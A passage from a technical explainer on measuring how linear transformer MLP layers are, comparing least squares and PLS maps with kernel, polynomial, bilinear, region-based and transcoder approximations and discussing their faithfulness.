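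With b = −2, y still rises one for one with x whenever the unit fires, but the fit explains only 9 per cent of the variance in y. Standardising the later layer can move the unit up the ranking but doesn't change this R². A unit that detects a rare word or an unusual error would typically behave like this.

### Finding out what the fit has missed

A low held-out R² may come from nonlinearity, too few components, too few inputs, or information that reaches the later layer from elsewhere, such as another token. Comparing PLS with a full least squares fit, or with ridge regression if inputs are scarce, shows how much of the shortfall comes from using too few components. A nonlinear predictor, such as a small neural network trained on the same two tables, shows how much more of the later layer can be predicted from the earlier one.

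A nonlinear predictor that is too weak understates how much of a linear fit's error comes from nonlinearity. In the second MLP of llama-160m, Whipp obtained a held-out R² of 0.40 with least squares and 0.48 with a small network that had one hidden layer and a sixth of the original MLP's parameters. An MLP's output depends only on its own input, so apart from estimation error, all 60 points of variance that least squares left unexplained are due to nonlinearity. The small network recovered only 8 of them, and the other 52 could be mistaken for the effect of missing information. For adjacent layers, the best nonlinear predictor is the network's own computation, which the researcher can run directly.

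Residuals can show what kind of nonlinearity is present. Least squares residuals are uncorrelated with every unit in the earlier layer in the fitting data, but they may still depend on those units. For y = |x|, a plot of the residual against x is V-shaped, and the residual has a correlation of 0.94 with x². For the gate, the residual is x₁ multiplied by the centred x₂.

Searching for such patterns is harder in a wide layer. A layer with 4,096 units has 8.4 million squares and pairwise products, and with 10,000 inputs, chance alone would give some of them correlations of about 0.05. Using only the 50 leading principal components of the earlier layer reduces the number of terms to 1,275. PLS scores would be a poor substitute for these components because they tend to leave out the directions involved in the connections that PLS missed.

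Refitting on subsets of the inputs can recover a connection that cancels out overall. For |x|, separate fits to positive and negative x are exact, with slopes of 1 and −1. For the gate with zero means, the slope from x₁ is 0.80 when x₂ is positive and −0.80 when x₂ is negative, and each fit explains 64 per cent of the variance. Splitting by a unit unrelated to the gate would give slopes of zero in both halves, so the researcher needs some idea where to split. In a gated MLP, the architecture shows which numbers the layer multiplies together.

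For a ReLU unit, the natural subset is the inputs on which it fires. If only one matrix multiplication comes before the ReLU, the relation is exactly linear on those inputs, and least squares recovers the weights. With 4,096 earlier units and a unit that fires on 2.3 per cent of inputs, this takes about 180,000 inputs, because only those on which the unit fires can be used. In other cases, selecting inputs by the value of the later unit can create or distort correlations.

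### How linear the MLPs of trained transformers are

An early attempt to measure this is *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, from 2021. The researchers trained a linear layer to imitate each component and scored it by the average cosine similarity between its output and the component's real output. The outputs of a BERT layer tend to point in similar directions, so even a poor imitation can get a high cosine. To correct for this, they measured the average cosine a between random pairs of outputs and converted each score s to

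(s − a)/(1 − a).

A cosine of 0.8 therefore counts as 0.6 if random pairs already have a cosine of 0.5.

BERT's MLPs became less linear over the first three layers, stayed about as linear until around the tenth, and became more linear again at the end. The researchers then replaced the MLPs with their linear imitations, one after another from the last layer backwards, and retrained the model on a language task. It was about as accurate as a model with the MLPs removed, which suggests that the MLPs' useful contribution was nonlinear. However, the researchers trained the linear layers by gradient descent for only three epochs. This can end far from the least squares solution, as it did for GPT-2's second block, so BERT may be more linear than measured.

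Whipp's exact least squares fits are better evidence for small models. In GPT-2, the sixth to tenth blocks all had an R² of 0.40 or less, so a PLS map with any number of components would miss most of what the MLP does in those blocks. The values for individual blocks are less certain than the overall pattern. The eleventh block, for example, had an R² of 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with more tokens, and 0.43 on average in cross-validation.

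Whipp also fitted linear maps to two MLPs in the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and got an R² of 0.04 to 0.07. For the median output unit, the linear map predicted worse than the unit's mean, with an R² of −0.02 in one block and −0.21 in the other. Overfitting may explain part of this. If the fit used 12,000 tokens, as in the main survey, least squares with 2,048 input units would give an R² of about −0.2 for an output that no linear map could predict. PLS with fewer components or a ridge penalty might do better, so this result doesn't yet show that larger models are less linear.

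For whole transformer blocks, *Variance Is Not Importance* reports an R² of about 0.95 throughout GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, R² rises from 0.17 in the first block to 0.58 in the sixteenth and 0.93 in the last. The GPT-2 values are much higher than Whipp's for the middle MLPs, probably because the two studies fitted different maps, so the numbers are not comparable.

The nonlinear remainder may be important even when R² is high. Whipp replaced the models' original MLPs with the linear maps, one at a time, and measured the increase in perplexity.

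| MLP | R² of the linear map | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first block | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| Pythia-160m, first block | 0.92 | 52 |
| llama-160m, first block | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, fourth block | 0.98 | 40 |

The original perplexity of llama-160m was about 41, and the linear map with an R² of 0.96 raised it by 76, nearly tripling it. Adding a small nonlinear term to the map reduced the increase to 43 while raising R² by only 0.002. The linear map failed in directions that had little variance but strongly affected the model's predictions.

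*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* tests the same kind of replacement in larger models. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any one of the 36 MLPs raised perplexity by between 0.4 and 3.7 per cent. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase ranged from 1.9 per cent in the eleventh layer to 513 per cent in the first. A small increase doesn't prove that the MLP is nearly linear, because the model may depend little on that MLP. In BERT, linear imitations did no better than leaving the MLP out.

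The paper also shows that the errors fall unevenly across tokens, which an average would not show. In the middle of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the loss by 0.003 for the median token, but by 0.45 or more for the worst 5 per cent.

These difficult tokens were hard to identify in advance. The paper lists 221 tokens for which the linear map did badly on average in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that occurred often enough in other articles, only 47 still belonged on the list. Grouping the activations into 20 clusters didn't help, since every cluster mixed easy and difficult cases. Whether a word needed the nonlinearity depended on its context. Refitting PLS for each word or cluster would therefore probably not isolate the inputs on which a linear map fails.

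### Replacing the line with a curve

Kernel PLS transforms the earlier layer's activations nonlinearly and then applies ordinary PLS. Polson and colleagues trace it to a 2001 paper by Rosipal and Trejo. Adding x² as a second column beside x lets one component explain 88 per cent of the variance in y = |x|, up from zero. Adding all pairwise products allows PLS to fit the gate exactly.

With thousands of units, the transformed table would be enormous, but the algorithm doesn't need to build it. In NIPALS, w is proportional to Xᵀu, so the scores t = Xw are proportional to XXᵀu. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of rows of X. Kernel PLS replaces each dot product with a kernel, a function that gives the dot product of the transformed rows. For rows x and x′ with dot product d, the kernel (1 + d)² corresponds to a table with columns for every unit, every square and every pairwise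 product.

Kernel PLS uses a matrix with one row and one column per token, so 100,000 tokens need 10 billion entries. Ordinary PLS can work from covariance matrices whose size doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Kernel PLS components are also harder to interpret, because their coefficients belong to tokens rather than units. No coefficient corresponds directly to a trained weight, and finding which units drive a component takes further analysis.

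Polson and colleagues keep the linear directions and make only the relation between the scores nonlinear. Ordinary PLS predicts the later scores u from the earlier scores t with a straight line, while their method trains a neural network to do this instead. The directions remain readable, and the network can learn any curve that links the scores. When they reanalysed data on orange juice preferences, they found evidence of nonlinearity in this relation.

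Fitting a neural network between the PLS scores allows for a curved relation, but the directions still come from covariances. Suppose a layer has 100 independent units, x₁ is distributed symmetrically about zero, and a later unit computes |x₁|. All the covariances with |x₁| are zero, so PLS chooses a direction by chance, and a network that receives only this score can't recover x₁. If the later unit instead computes y = x₁x₂, and x₂ has a nonzero mean, PLS finds x₁ but not x₂, and the network between the scores would explain no more than a straight line. The network helps only when PLS has found the right directions and the relation along them is curved.

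Another option is to approximate the MLP with a polynomial. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the best linear and quadratic approximations of an MLP from its weights, assuming that the inputs are Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. The linear approximation is the same least squares map that PLS reaches with all components, but Belrose and Rigg calculate the covariances from the weights instead of estimating them from activations.

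In a network with one hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits, the quadratic approximation explained more than 95 per cent of the variance in the output. The linear approximation got worse between roughly 500 and 4,000 training steps but the quadratic one hardly changed, so at this stage the network was mainly learning relations that a quadratic can describe.

Belrose and Rigg also tested whether the linear map identified directions that mattered. They removed the map's leading directions from the images, much as one would remove a PLS component from a layer. Removing four of the 784 directions reduced the network's accuracy to below 50 per cent, and removing ten reduced it almost to chance, although people could still read the digits. So a linear map can find directions that a nonlinear network depends on, at least in this simple case.

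The single-unit calculations suggest that quadratics fit units that are often active well and rarely active units poorly. For max(0, x), the best quadratic raises the variance explained from 73 to 97 per cent. For max(0, x − 2), which fires on 2.3 per cent of inputs, the rise is from 9 to only 35 per cent, because a smooth curve with one bend cannot stay flat over nearly all inputs and then rise sharply.

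Whipp tested a restricted quadratic on transformers, which kept the least squares map and added 16 terms, each the product of the MLP input's projections onto two learned directions. The median gain in R² was below 0.01, the largest was 0.13, and the gain didn't correlate with how nonlinear the MLP was. This rules out a few simple gates as the explanation for what the linear map misses. A quadratic with many more terms might still capture it, because an MLP in GPT-2 has 3,072 hidden units and each can contribute its own curvature.

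Fitting a full quadratic takes a lot of computation. Even for the digit images it has 307,720 terms per output, and the covariance matrix of those terms has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from a solution for simpler inputs and improved it by gradient descent.

### Layers built from products

If a network contains only products and sums, a researcher can read the nonlinear connections from its weights without fitting anything. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study gated MLPs without the usual nonlinear function. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input. Any output is then a weighted sum of squares and pairwise products of the input units, and a symmetric matrix Q contains the weights:

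y = xQxᵀ.

For the gate y = x₁x₂, both off-diagonal entries of Q are 1/2 and the diagonal entries are zero. Its eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, and the eigenvectors give

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4.

So a gate appears as two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign.

Pearce and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in a small language model trained on children's stories. One output feature becomes active when the current word is a negation such as "not", and it reverses the sentiment of the predicted next word. Its two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66. Products between negation features and sentiment features were large, while products within each group were almost zero, so the output needs both. A linear map would have to give each its own fixed effect. Values computed from the two leading eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation.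 Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand, but in three language models two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, on inputs where those features were active.

They also tried the method on a task with a known answer. An image counted as positive if it resembled either a particular picture of the digit 1 or that picture's negative. Like |x|, this rule gives the same result for opposite inputs, so a linear fit is likely to miss much of it. The weights of a bilinear network trained on the task had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was enough to perform the task.

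Unlike PLS components, the eigenvectors of Q don't depend on which inputs a researcher records. But the weights alone don't show which products occur on real inputs. The eigenvectors are also orthogonal, like singular vectors, and Pearce and colleagues expect this to make them harder to interpret when many matter. In deep networks, the method also needs meaningful output directions to start from, and these came from sparse autoencoders trained on activations.

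The main drawback is that the network must be trained with bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers performed as well as standard gated ones for the same training time and slightly worse for the same amount of data. Most existing models don't have bilinear layers, so a quadratic only approximates their layers.

### A separate linear map for each region

A ReLU network is exactly linear within any region of inputs where the same units fire. The absolute value function, for example, has two such regions. A layer with thousands of hidden units can have far more regions than anyone could fit separately, but a modest number of linear maps might still improve on a single one.

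One way to choose the regions is to group the earlier layer's activations. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream of two language models as up to 32,000 overlapping regions, each with a centre and ten directions along which activations vary around it. Some regions correspond to a single word, such as "National" in different contexts, and others to a broad subject such as films. In most tests, moving the activations towards a region's centre steered the model's output better than using sparse autoencoder features did.

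Shafran and colleagues describe a single layer rather than a map between two. A researcher could extend the idea by running PLS within each region, but each fit would have little data. Their 100 million activations, divided among 32,000 regions, average about 3,000 per region. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, more than the number of activations in a typical region, so ordinary least squares would have no unique solution there. PLS with a few components would still work.

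The regions may also be unsuited to this purpose, because they depend on where activations are common rather than on where the later layer's behaviour changes. If x₁ and x₂ are Gaussian, the method could put all their values into one region, and the fit for the gate x₁x₂ would still be zero. The mixed clusters in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* suggest that the same problem occurs in a real network.

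Local fits also produce a separate list of components for each region instead of a single short list, so someone has to work out which components in different regions represent the same connection.

### Transcoders and the wrong mechanism

A transcoder approximates an MLP using a wider hidden layer in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. Researchers introduced transcoders for circuit analysis in 2024, hoping that each feature would have one clear meaning. For y = |x|, a transcoder needs only two features, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and at most one is active on any input.

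*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) handles context-dependent connections by splitting the link between features into a part that is the same for every input and a part that depends on the input. PLS mixes the two into one average. The paper found that transcoders trained on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

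A later version adds a linear map that bypasses the sparse features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) calls it a skip transcoder, and in row-vector notation its output is

f(x) = TopK(xE + b)D + xS + a,

where E and D are the matrices into and out of the sparse features, TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, b and a are constants, and S is the linear map. On Pythia-160m, the linear map improved the approximation without lowering the features' interpretability scores. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adds that plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct activations less accurately than sparse autoencoders, and that the linear map corrects this.

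S has the same form as the map that PLS fits, and the 2025 paper suggests a singular value decomposition of S as future work. But the two maps would generally differ, because training adjusts S together with the sparse features, so S only has to fit what they leave over. A researcher could instead fit PLS first and train sparse features on the residuals. For a single ReLU unit, PLS would then capture x/2 and the features would have to capture |x|/2.

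Transcoders need much more training data than PLS. The skip transcoders on Pythia-160m were trained on 8 billion tokens, while a few hundred thousand can be enough for PLS. Transcoders also return thousands of features that someone has to interpret.

A more serious objection is that a transcoder can predict the MLP's output well while using a different mechanism from the MLP. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly the expected pairs of ReLU features. When Olah made 5 per cent of the training inputs identical, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised that input and produced the whole answer for it.

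The original network has no such feature. The transcoder learned it because training penalises active features, and one special feature incurs a smaller penalty than three general ones. Olah found that it appeared only when the data contained repetition and training included this penalty. The transcoder's output is right for the repeated input, so the prediction error doesn't reveal the problem, but the explanation is wrong and might fail on other inputs.

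The Jacobian does reveal it, because at the repeated input each output of the real network depends only on its own input, while each of the transcoder's first three outputs depends on all three. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, which can be estimated with little compute by comparing their effects on random vectors. The penalty removed the special feature, although some of the others remained slightly distorted. He describes the note as very preliminary and doubts that matching the Jacobians perfectly would be desirable in a real model, where features share units.

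PLS has no penalty on active features, so such a penalty wouldn't cause it to memorise an input. But it can also fit well with the wrong connections. This happened when one earlier unit was the absolute value of the other, and the fit still explained all the variance. Changing the earlier layer slightly and comparing the real response with the predicted one is a check that works for both methods.

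Olah also argues that predicting one step at a time limits how far the approximation's mechanism can diverge from the network's, because the approximation has to match the network's activations after every step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example of divergence without this restriction, in a toy network that computes logical functions in several steps. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write directly to several later layers, replaced the chain of steps with a sum of single-step connections that matched the network's behaviour. This is a good reason to fit adjacent layers rather than distant ones, whether with PLS or transcoders.
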